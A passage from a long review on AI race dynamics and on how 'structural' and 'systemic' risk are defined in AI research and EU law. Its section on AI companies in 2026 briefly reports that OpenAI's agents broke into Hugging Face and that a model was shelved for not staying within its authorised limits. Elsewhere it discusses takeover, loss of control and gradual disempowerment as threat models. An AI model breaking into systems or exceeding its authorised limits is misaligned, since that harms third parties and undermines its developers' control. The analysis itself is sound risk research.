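or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. For the two teams, a disaster now has a 50% chance, and each team expects 0.25, half of what it would get if both were fully safe.

A third team would lower s to 1/3 and raise the chance of disaster to 67%. Halving the enmity would restore full safety, and so would doubling μ, because skill would then matter more than skimping on safety. More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous if the two teams can see each other's capability. With e = 1, the leader's safety level can then be no higher than its lead. The average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster again rises to 67%.

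These results depend on a few strong assumptions. One is that a disaster hits every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a doubt that people would race "with no thought to safety". It also reports the objection that there may be no definite point at which anyone has won. If second place is still worth having, e is low and the danger shrinks quickly.

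Researchers also disagree about whether the race is a true dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players race however large the catastrophe would be, because each would suffer it equally whether it came first or second. That reasoning seems weaker if a player can make the catastrophe less likely by waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) isn't in a racer's own interest, because it adds to the risks and provokes opponents to race too, and the reward may be smaller than racers believe. If so, firms and governments race partly by mistake, and a good argument could persuade one of them to slow down even if the others didn't.

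### How much comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of the externality. In the model, three AI companies each decide how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Faster research helps a company succeed sooner and improves its chance of winning the prize, but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

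In the model, a month's delay reduces a company's expected gain by 2.75%. Of this, 0.25 points come from receiving the money later and 2.5 points from giving its rivals a better chance of winning. A company that delays alone also removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by delaying together. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's wait by everyone would improve the odds of survival by about 8.3%, three times 2.75%. A rule that slowed all three equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so they would gain from waiting another month as long as it improved the odds of survival by more than 0.25%.

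The scenario begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that suits them best, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan assumed the 75%, taking it from another scenario, so none of these figures is a forecast.

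Removing the contest for the prize closes about 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. But if each company already took full account of the danger from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39% of it. The contest and the externality make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, as the scenario assumes. The model therefore shows that a strong contest could explain such a fast race, but provides no independent evidence that it does.

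### Firms that could prevent failures but don't

Firms may take too little care even when they are not racing. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a failure can spread from one firm to others, and each firm chooses how much to spend on preventing failures that start inside it. The firm counts its own losses, including any harm that spreads through the network and returns to it, but ignores everyone else's.

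Suppose a software supplier has four customers, and a failure at the supplier has a one-in-four chance of spreading to each of them. If all five firms would lose the same amount, the expected harm to the customers combined equals the harm to the supplier. Under Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions about costs, the best level of prevention for the group is then twice what the supplier chooses, so a supplier that removes 30% of the risk that starts with it should remove 60%. A firm that cannot pass a failure on to anyone already chooses the best level for the group.

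The supplier's best choice in this model doesn't depend on what other firms do. Nagaraj and Lee therefore call the problem a pure externality and distinguish it from a coordination failure, in which each firm would be careful if it expected the others to be. Firms might solve a coordination failure by meeting, but in this model each would still have the same reason to spend too little on prevention, even if they all agreed that they were doing so.

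That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that dangers add up, which makes a firm's precautions equally worthwhile whatever other firms do. In practice, a firm with careless partners might decide that its own precautions were pointless, and a shared commitment could then help. Farhi and Tirole's banks are in a similar position, because short-term debt is most profitable for a bank when other banks rely on it too.

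### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

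Other motives would have led to the same change. A company with fast-growing sales benefits from fewer limits whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's managers may also have found the old pledge unworkable, or believed that the world is safer if a careful company leads AI development. Better evidence would come from a time when Anthropic had a clear lead and inadequate safeguards. If competition was the real obstacle to pausing, one would expect the company to pause then.

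On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and agreed that development needs to be paced. Musk also expressed support.

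The companies thus immediately offered a measure that need not slow them much, and left the pace of development to a joint agreement. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, but so would a leading firm that wanted its rivals to stop while it was ahead, or one that hoped to look responsible after a summer of security incidents. Firms give up nothing by endorsing a slowdown until one of them has to slow down. Competition law may also make rivals wary of agreeing on how fast to develop products.

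On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, companies respond to stronger safety measures partly by racing faster. Requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

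Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right, companies have enough reason to be careful on their own. A company hoping to catch up with the leaders would also have reason to oppose a slowdown, even if it thought the danger was serious.

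OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the bleakest models of the race. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it shelved the release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Neither step depended on rivals doing the same. The externality explains this better than the dilemma. OpenAI itself suffers some of the harm from such incidents, through investigations, angry customers and damage to its reputation, so it has a reason to prevent some of them. That reason may be much weaker when the harm falls on others.

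Explaining risky choices by competition can sound like excusing them. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to calling AI catastrophes accidents. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people would then think more careful developers were all that was needed and overlook the incentives that discourage care. One can accept both points in Citigroup's case, since Prince's competitors help to explain why the bank kept lending, but he still made the decision.

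### Gradual harm that ends in collapse

The financial models in this section end in a crisis that a supervisor could assign a date to. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote Hacker and colleagues' study of AI and systemic risk, describes a slower path to crisis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Existential risks threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. She calls such a risk decisive if a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, would cause the catastrophe. She calls it accumulative if AI contributes to many smaller harms, such as manipulated public debate, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

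Bank capital works in a similar way, since a third loss may ruin a bank that has survived two of the same size. But a bank can rebuild its capital from profits, and societies also repair themselves by passing laws, fixing computer systems and retraining workers. Smaller harms add up to a catastrophe only if they arrive faster than people can repair the damage. The harms also have no common unit, so it is hard to test whether they are adding up. Kasirzadeh's account partly addresses this, because the harms can interact. For example, people who no longer trust official information may ignore instructions during a cyberattack on the power grid. Researchers could check whether recovery from similar shocks slows over time, though no two shocks are quite alike.

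An accumulative catastrophe still ends with something breaking, so the financial concept fits it fairly well, apart from the long time it takes.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and others, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without a collapse or sudden takeover. These three systems serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work, companies and governments have less need to keep people content, and formal controls such as voting may weaken as well.

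Each step can be sensible. A company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. Households earn less from work and so have less influence as customers. The government collects more of its revenue from a few AI companies and less from wages, so it listens more to those companies. The companies can use their wealth to influence public opinion and the law, which makes the next step easier. Production may rise throughout, and every AI system may do what its owner wants. A company that refused to automate would lose business without changing the outcome.

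People can keep influence without working, as pensioners do today through their savings and votes. But a pensioner's property and vote depend on a state that still needs other people's work. Many people also own too little to live on if wages disappear.

Reliable AI advisers might help by warning people early and representing their interests. A warning alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a company that knows where the trend leads may still lose customers if it acts alone. But advisers that could negotiate agreements and check that others kept them might make joint action much easier. How serious the danger is therefore depends partly on whether AI improves cooperation as quickly as it replaces work.

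A more basic objection is that earlier machines also replaced a great deal of work, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and co-authors' argument applies only if AI can eventually replace people in nearly every role, including the new ones. Even then, a state that doesn't depend on taxing work may still serve its citizens. Norway, for example, earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government continued to need workers, officials and soldiers.

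Researchers could track the share of income that comes from work, the share of government revenue that comes from taxing it, and how closely policy follows what most voters want. A long fall in all three would support the argument, even if output kept growing.

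## Where AI research and EU law merged the two terms or kept them apart

Writers on AI rarely explain why they call a risk "structural" or "systemic", and some use both words for much the same thing. In 2023 Krueger put "structural risk" in the title of his post on accidents and misuse. Two years later he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose subtitle refers to "systemic existential risks", although the process it describes doesn't require any system to stop working. The choice of word matters more in law, where a company's duties can depend on what counts as a systemic risk.

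### How "systemic" took over the meaning of "structural"

A reader of Krueger's post asked where the word "structural" came from, because the related literature used "systemic". They cited system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people design and run a whole operation, as well as in the part that broke. Another reader pointed to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. Neither mentioned banking. One exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests that some AI researchers took "systemic" from engineering, where it already meant something close to "structural", and weren't thinking of bank failures.

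Other texts simply switch between the two terms. The forum post *What we're missing* argues that structural risks get too little attention, then says that leading thinkers have a poor record on "systemic risks".

Legal writers knew the term "structural risk" while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accidents, misuse and structural risks, and refers readers to Zwetsloot and Dafoe for an explanation of structural risk. But the final Act, in 2024, defined "systemic risk" instead.

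The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, makes the same substitution. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond to misuse and accidents, so "systemic" replaces Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "structural". Of the six topics the 2025 edition discussed as systemic risks, only one, market concentration and single points of failure, resembles systemic risk in finance. The 2026 edition had just two topics, the labour market and human autonomy, and neither resembles systemic risk in finance.

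*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews how academics describe systemic risks from AI. A search of three databases found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers screened every title and abstract, checked 112 documents more thoroughly and kept 86. Those 86 documents yielded 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. The categories include discrimination, warfare, the environment, and harm to animals and to AI systems that might be able to suffer.

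Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that "systemic risk" in finance usually means the possible collapse of a whole financial system, but they adopt the AI Act's definition and take it to cover large-scale risks to society. Financial instability therefore becomes one example within the economy category, which is one of 13. Their 50 sources of systemic risk include the mechanisms that economists study (algorithmic monoculture, links between networks and dependence on a provider) as well as terrorist access and AI's energy use. They also include "dangerous development races", so the incentives behind structural risk become another source of systemic risk.

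This breadth comes partly from the search. Uuk and colleagues looked for phrases such as "existential risk", "societal impact" and "structural risk" as well as "systemic risk". The 86 documents are therefore not evidence that academics use "systemic" so broadly, since many of them may never use the word. The categories are also provisional, because they come from a rapid first reading, and the researchers didn't judge how plausible any of the risks were. A regulator could use the categories to check for kinds of harm it has overlooked, but they are less useful for choosing a remedy, because the economy category includes both financial instability and growing inequality.

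Uuk and colleagues also conclude that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative and more like climate change than a sudden event. A bank run, by contrast, can destroy a sound bank within days.

### Texts that kept structural risk separate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. It groups risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A misaligned AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, whereas one that makes a mistake doesn't know its output will do harm. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and nobody could have prevented the harm "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

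Dafoe co-wrote the paper, and its definition extends the 2019 test to AI systems. Structural risk would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, because the owners might be in conflict with each other.

An overview in the same paper describes structural risk more loosely, as harm for which no single agent is at fault. But suppose two companies each release an untested system, and either system would have been enough to black out a city. Both companies are at fault, yet neither could have prevented the blackout alone. The wording about prevention handles this case better. It also avoids the problem Rohin Shah himself had raised in reply to Krueger, that "structural" seems to excuse everyone.

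Shah and colleagues stress that their four areas overlap and don't cover everything. They chose the areas by the kind of remedy each needs, and they leave structural risks out of their plan because each often needs its own approach. A developer is also badly placed to provide a remedy that takes a new norm or institution. Some of the technical work could still help. For example, if developers learn to train models to follow almost any specification, governments can impose requirements that are too vague to write as exact rules. Leaving structural risks out is reasonable in a technical plan, but if every developer does the same, governments have to do the remaining work on those risks.

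Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk by its causes. He starts from a distinction in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI helps to cause, then adds feedback loops.

- An antecedent structural cause is something in society that comes before the AI hazard. For example, a race between companies may lead one of them to release a model before testing it properly.
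- With an antecedent AI system cause, the technology comes first and changes society, as social media algorithms may have done by steering people towards more extreme content.
- In a deleterious feedback loop, society and technology make each other worse. States that distrust one another's autonomous weapons may build more of their own, which deepens the distrust.

Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. A more serious problem is that his classes are broad enough to include almost any risk. He lists the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an AI system cause, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call that misuse, because stopping the person who wants the weapon would prevent the harm. He also writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He may be right, but if "structural" describes most risks, it no longer distinguishes those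 that need a different remedy.

Kilian keeps the word "structural" but mixes the idea with systemic risk. He explains structural risk through complex systems, in which small disturbances can spread until the whole system fails, which is close to how economists describe contagion. In one of his examples, a state builds a freely available model into its defence systems without knowing about a critical flaw, which endangers other states connected to the same networks. An economist would recognise this as common exposure followed by contagion, and better testing by one developer might have prevented it.

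| Text | Term | What it covers | Does a system have to stop working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Systemic | Any large-scale harm to society | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Systemic | Jobs, unequal access to AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, copyright | Only at a single point of failure |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Systemic | Jobs and human autonomy | No |
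| Shah and colleagues | Structural | Harm that no change to one person or AI system would have prevented | No |
| Kilian | Structural | Interactions between AI and society, including incentives and imbalances of power | No, but it may |

### The Digital Services Act's list

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online services such as social networks and marketplaces. The largest platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and then take steps to reduce them. But the Act never defines systemic risk. As Hacker and colleagues explain, Article 34 instead lists four groups of risks:

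- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Companies must also consider how their design adds to these risks, especially the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. The list of risks is open-ended, and some legal scholars argue that it already covers a platform's energy use, since climate damage threatens health and rights.

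Without a definition, it is hard to say when a harm becomes systemic. If a hundred users of a social network receive death threats, the Act sets no threshold at which these separate crimes become a systemic risk. One of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, points to how quickly and widely material spreads. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues worry that political pressure and negotiation with the platforms will decide the meaning instead. Others ask which system the Act means, since it could be the whole platform, its recommender, its advertising or the wider digital world. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario add that computer scientists, engineers and lawyers can each model the same risk in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between the models.

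The listed risks have little to do with breakdown. For example, a social network that never has an outage may spread illegal material more effectively than one with frequent outages.

### The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, but only for general-purpose AI models. Companies that provide models posing systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The table shows this definition beside the one in the regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board.

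| | Financial regulation of 2010 | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | Any source | The "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models |
| What stops working | The financial system, at least in part | Nothing in particular |
| Which harm counts | Serious harm to the internal market and the real economy | A significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to people or society |
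| How the harm spreads | Any way | Down the value chain, from a model to the products that use it |

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see three ways to read "specific". On the strictest reading, the risk must be one that only the most advanced models pose. This would exclude nearly every risk, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On a gradual reading, the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater. On the loosest reading, the risk only has to come from something that advanced models do, such as producing text, even if older models do it too. They would prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the gradual one fits the law best. According to one of the Act's recitals, systemic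 risk increases with a model's capabilities, and the official guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as going beyond ordinary text production.

The gradual reading has odd results. If an older model would raise the number of successful attacks on hospital computers from 100 a year to 110, and a new model would raise it to 200, the 90 extra attacks are specific to the new model's capabilities. But if each model would give dangerously wrong advice to 50,000 patients a year, that risk isn't specific to the new model, so under this reading it isn't systemic, no matter how many patients are harmed.

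False statements by chatbots, known as hallucinations, are hard to call a risk specific to the most advanced models if better models make fewer of them. A 2024 study that Hacker and colleagues cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. A better model's errors may do more harm because they are more convincing, but this would need evidence for each use. Large-scale discrimination fits the definition more easily because people use the most advanced models so widely and because some studies find that implicit bias increases with a model's size, though the evidence on size and bias is mixed.

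A model can also stop posing systemic risk without changing. If rivals overtake it, its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models, although the same hospitals may still depend on it.

The clause "having a significant impact on the Union market" is the part of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk closest to the financial definition, which also mentions the internal market. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to remove barriers to trade between member states, which may explain the wording. If "market" means only commerce, a model that damaged elections would qualify only if the damage also had economic effects. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader meaning that includes the rights on which the EU has built its market, and want lawmakers to drop the clause. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*,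 doubts that the clause makes much difference. The Digital Services Act refers to risks "in the Union" without mentioning the market, but it rests on the same power over trade.

The market impact can come from the models' "reach", meaning how widely people use them, or from harm that has already happened or that a company could reasonably foresee. The harm can be to fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health, or to "society as a whole". Because reasonably foreseeable harm is enough, a regulator needn't wait for harm to happen. Palumbo notes that the list looks complete, but that "society as a whole" is vague enough to leave it practically open.

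The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain." A value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw that spreads this way reaches every product built on the model, which is a case of common exposure through a monoculture. The clause fits less well when agents built on different models pass a failure to one another, or when models from separate companies make the same mistake.

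The Act's Recital 110 is broader than the definition. It mentions disruption of critical sectors and describes contagion as a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community. It also lists many influences on systemic risk, including misuse, a model's reliability, its access to tools and how a company distributes it, but it doesn't list competition between developers.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

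A Code of Practice, which experts drafted and which appeared in July 2025, helps companies comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 discusses the same dangers but doesn't classify any of them as systemic risks. It puts weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The two documents appeared about seven months apart, and their lists of systemic risks have no items in common.

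The Code's choice is also nearly the reverse of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted, since its four risks are mostly very large-scale misuse and accidents. Competition may well make each of them more likely, but the Code names the resulting danger rather than causes such as competition.

Hacker and colleagues report that people disagreed during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which may already be happening but are harder for companies to assess. As a compromise, an appendix to the Code recognises risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and companies must consider all of these when they look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. Hacker and colleagues fear that in practice companies will concentrate on those four.

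The Code also lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Some of these could describe a banking crisis, such as great speed, compounding effects and damage that is hard to reverse. The Code's description of how harm unfolds therefore still resembles the financial concept, even though the four risks it names have little to do with finance.

### Whether the law looks for risk in the wrong place

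Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act attributes systemic risk to the capabilities of a single model, while decades of finance research attribute it to interactions between institutions. They propose four dimensions for recognising systemic risk in AI: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective (more than the sum of the harms to individuals), whether it may be irreversible, and whether the system is too complex for anyone to fully predict how the harm will spread.

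On this view, a chatbot that gets somebody's birthday wrong does no systemic harm. But if false documents became so common that courts could no longer rely on written evidence, the harm would be collective, because it would reach people who had never used a chatbot.

Hacker and colleagues then distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise.

- Single model: many organisations rely on one model or platform, so the same biased output can affect hiring, lending and content moderation.
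- Several models: models with similar training data or designs fail together, or AI agents fail in parallel.
- Model and platform: a platform spreads what a model produces. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated sexual images of people without their consent, and X gave them an audience.
- Model and institution: AI becomes part of policing, finance or government. If police use a system trained on biased records to decide where to patrol, they may make more arrests in the same places and so produce more biased records.

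These levels cover common exposure, feedback and some contagion far better than Article 3(65) does. But competition between developers has no level of its own, so a race in which every company cuts its testing would show up only after the models had failed. Hacker and colleagues write that AI in institutions can "create structural risks", and so treat structural risk as part of systemic risk. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, structure also includes the pressures on the people who build the technology.

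The dimensions may also be too broad. Hacker and colleagues conclude that AI's environmental harm is systemic because its energy use adds to climate change on a large scale and the damage lasts for centuries. By the same reasoning, cement and air travel are also systemic risks. That may be a sensible use of "systemic", but the word then no longer describes how AI systems fail or depend on one another.

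The law has good reason to focus on single models. Bank regulators also impose duties on single institutions, even to protect the whole system, because someone has to be responsible for obeying a rule. The macroprudential supervisor that Borio described sets each bank's rules according to how much the bank adds to the system's losses. In that respect the AI Act is closer to financial regulation than Hacker and colleagues suggest. The more important difference is in what the regulator measures. A bank's contribution to the system's losses depends on its links and on the condition of other banks, whereas a model's capabilities are the same whoever uses it.

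Some of the gravest dangers also don't depend on wide use. Palumbo points out that a provider can create systemic risk under the AI Act even if it has few customers. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon might need only one customer to cause great harm, so a regulator that waited until many institutions relied on the model would act too late. Developers can also test for such an ability before release, while hardly anyone can test in advance how thousands of companies and agents will interact. Shah and colleagues give much the same reason for leaving structural risks out of a developer's plan.

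Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models, for instance by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training. A clear limit spares small companies and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. But Hacker and colleagues object to building that limit into the definition of systemic risk, which would imply that models outside it never pose such a risk.

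The criticism of the definition is correct, but correcting it would have practical consequences. If hallucinations were classified as a systemic risk, companies that already have systemic-risk duties would have to assess and reduce hallucinations too. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the benefit justified the extra work, and whether it would distract those companies' safety teams from the risks of weapons and loss of control.

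### Risks from systems and risks to systems

Palumbo asks what the word "systemic" adds to "risk" in the two EU laws. A risk might be systemic because it comes from a system, such as a platform or an AI model, or because it threatens a system in society, such as elections or public debate. He concludes that the laws cover both, and gives a reason to think that threats to social systems matter more. If coming from a platform or a model were enough to make a risk systemic, lawmakers would not have needed a new category, because an ordinary risk assessment would already have to consider how the technology spreads harm.

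Palumbo's reading assumes that lawmakers add a word only when they need it, but they may have borrowed "systemic" from financial law because it sounded serious and familiar. Still, the recitals of both laws support the reading, because they describe large-scale harm to things society depends on.

In banking, it is fairly easy to see risks both to and from the financial system. A run threatens the system, and the loss of credit that follows threatens everyone else. Digital law has no equally clear account of the systems it protects. Palumbo suggests starting from the interests protected by the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. That helps with democracy and public health, but fundamental rights belong to individuals, and it is unclear which system fails when a company violates them. There is also no accepted theory of how a platform or a model damages democracy. A company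 assessing its effect on "civic discourse" has no equivalent of Eisenberg and Noe's method for calculating who would go unpaid after a default.

Palumbo finds the concepts of systemic risk in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act similar in practice because they protect largely the same interests. He also cites a recital under which a company that has met its duties for a very large platform counts as having met the AI Act's duties for a model built into it, unless other significant risks appear. Hacker and colleagues think the laws can treat the same harm differently. If a very large search engine generates false claims about a candidate, the Digital Services Act covers the risk to the election, but the AI Act may not, because the problem isn't specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues have the better argument on this point, since two laws can protect the same interests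 but cover different threats to them.

### Sorting four cases

The table compares the financial meaning of systemic risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's meaning of structural risk and the AI Act's definition.

| Case | Systemic, as in finance? | Structural? | Systemic under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update disables many hospitals | Yes, if hospital care in a region breaks down | The shared dependence may be, but the fault isn't | Doubtful |
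| AI creates pressure to strike first in a nuclear crisis | Only if deterrence counts as a system | Yes | Very doubtful |
| People slowly lose bargaining power as AI replaces their work | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Rivals cut their testing while relying on one model | Yes | Yes | In part |

Suppose several hospitals use the same advanced AI model to manage admissions, and a bad update makes it unusable. This is the case closest to a banking crisis, because the hospitals are all exposed to one company's mistake, as in the CrowdStrike outage, and whether the whole system fails depends on how many other hospitals can take their patients. It is hard to call this a systemic risk under the AI Act, although Recital 110 mentions disruption of critical sectors. The Act requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, and an outage of an older model would have had the same effect.

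Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of a structural risk is a nuclear crisis in which AI makes a state's hidden missiles easier to find. Calling this a systemic risk would add little, though it could meet Kaufman and Scott's definition if deterrence counts as a system and war as its breakdown. Financial safeguards such as bank capital and limits on lending have no obvious equivalent between two frightened governments, which need ways to reassure each other, such as agreements to leave some missiles hidden. The AI Act would hardly apply, since it exempts AI systems built solely for military use.

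*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the slow loss of bargaining power, which can happen without anything failing the way a bank does. This case may fit the AI Act's definition better than the hospital outage, since replacing people in nearly every job would probably require the most advanced models and would affect "society as a whole". But a company that examined only its own model would have great difficulty detecting the harm, because it comes from the combined decisions of thousands of employers. The harm also isn't among the Code's four risks.

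In the last case, twenty companies build medical software on the same model and compete to launch first. The model has a dangerous flaw. Suppose each company's testing has a 30% chance of finding it, independently of the others, and any company that finds it warns the rest. The chance that all twenty miss it is less than 0.1%. If competition leads each company to cut its testing until its chance of finding the flaw is 5%, the chance that all twenty miss it rises to 36%. Because the products share the model, the flaw would then cause harm at every hospital that uses any of them.

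If a single company restored its full testing, the chance that everyone missed the flaw would fall only from 36% to 26%, and that company would pay for all the extra testing. More variety among the models would limit the damage from any one flaw but would not reduce the pressure to cut testing. A rule requiring all twenty companies to test properly would remove that pressure, though they would still depend on one model. The AI Act's focus on single models helps here, because the shared model's provider can find the flaw on behalf of all twenty. But the Act requires the provider to look only if the flaw counts as a systemic risk, which raises the difficulty with "specific" again.

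## How regulators decide which institutions are systemically important

Besides a definition of systemic risk, regulators need a procedure for designation, which is an official decision to put an institution, service or model under stricter rules because of its importance to a system. Financial regulators have tried fixed size thresholds, a numerical score and votes on individual companies. Courts and later governments have reversed some of the results.

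### From payment systems to whole economies

According to Hacker and colleagues, systemic risk entered policy most notably with the Lamfalussy report of 1990. A committee of central bankers led by Alexandre Lamfalussy, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, wrote the report. They studied netting, in which banks add up what they owe one another during a day and pay only the difference.

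Suppose bank A owes B 100 million euros, B owes C 90 million and C owes A 80 million. Without netting, the banks have to move 270 million. With netting, A pays 20 million, and B and C receive 10 million each. If A fails before it pays and the system cancels all of A's payments for the day, B loses the 100 million it was due from A and has to pay C 90 million instead of receiving 10 million.

The report recommended that a netting system should at least be able to complete the day's payments if the member with the largest net debt failed to pay. In the example, that means having 20 million available to cover A. Nobody has to judge which banks are important, because the day's payments determine which member is the largest debtor. Hacker and colleagues say the report influenced later rules, and they cite the EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 as an example of that decade's rules for payment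 and securities systems.

Unlike a payment system, a whole financial system has no list of members and no single clear function. In 2010 the EU and the United States each created a body to monitor its financial system. The European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings and recommendations, but it doesn't designate companies. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if it finds that the company's financial distress or mix of activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. The Dodd-Frank Act applied stricter rules to every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets, without a council vote.

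### The score for global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank standards, took a different approach in 2011. It scores banks in five categories, each worth 20% of the overall score. A bank's score in a category is its share of the combined total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The last column of the table gives the shares of an invented bank.

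| Category | What the Committee measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, other assets and some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet | 3% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions, debts to them, and securities the bank has issued | 2% |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets the bank holds for customers, underwriting and trading | 4% |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 1% |
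| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | 2% |

The average is 2.4%, or 240 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank with at least 130 points counts as globally important and must hold extra capital, called a surcharge. This is 1% of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) up to 229 points, 1.5% from 230 to 329, 2% from 330 to 429 and 2.5% from 430 to 529. From 530 points the surcharge is 3.5%, which is meant to discourage banks from growing that far. The invented bank's surcharge is therefore 1.5%, or 6 billion euros if it has 400 billion euros of risk-weighted assets. Large American banks also calculate a second score, in which reliance on short-term borrowing replaces substitutability, and must meet whichever surcharge is higher.

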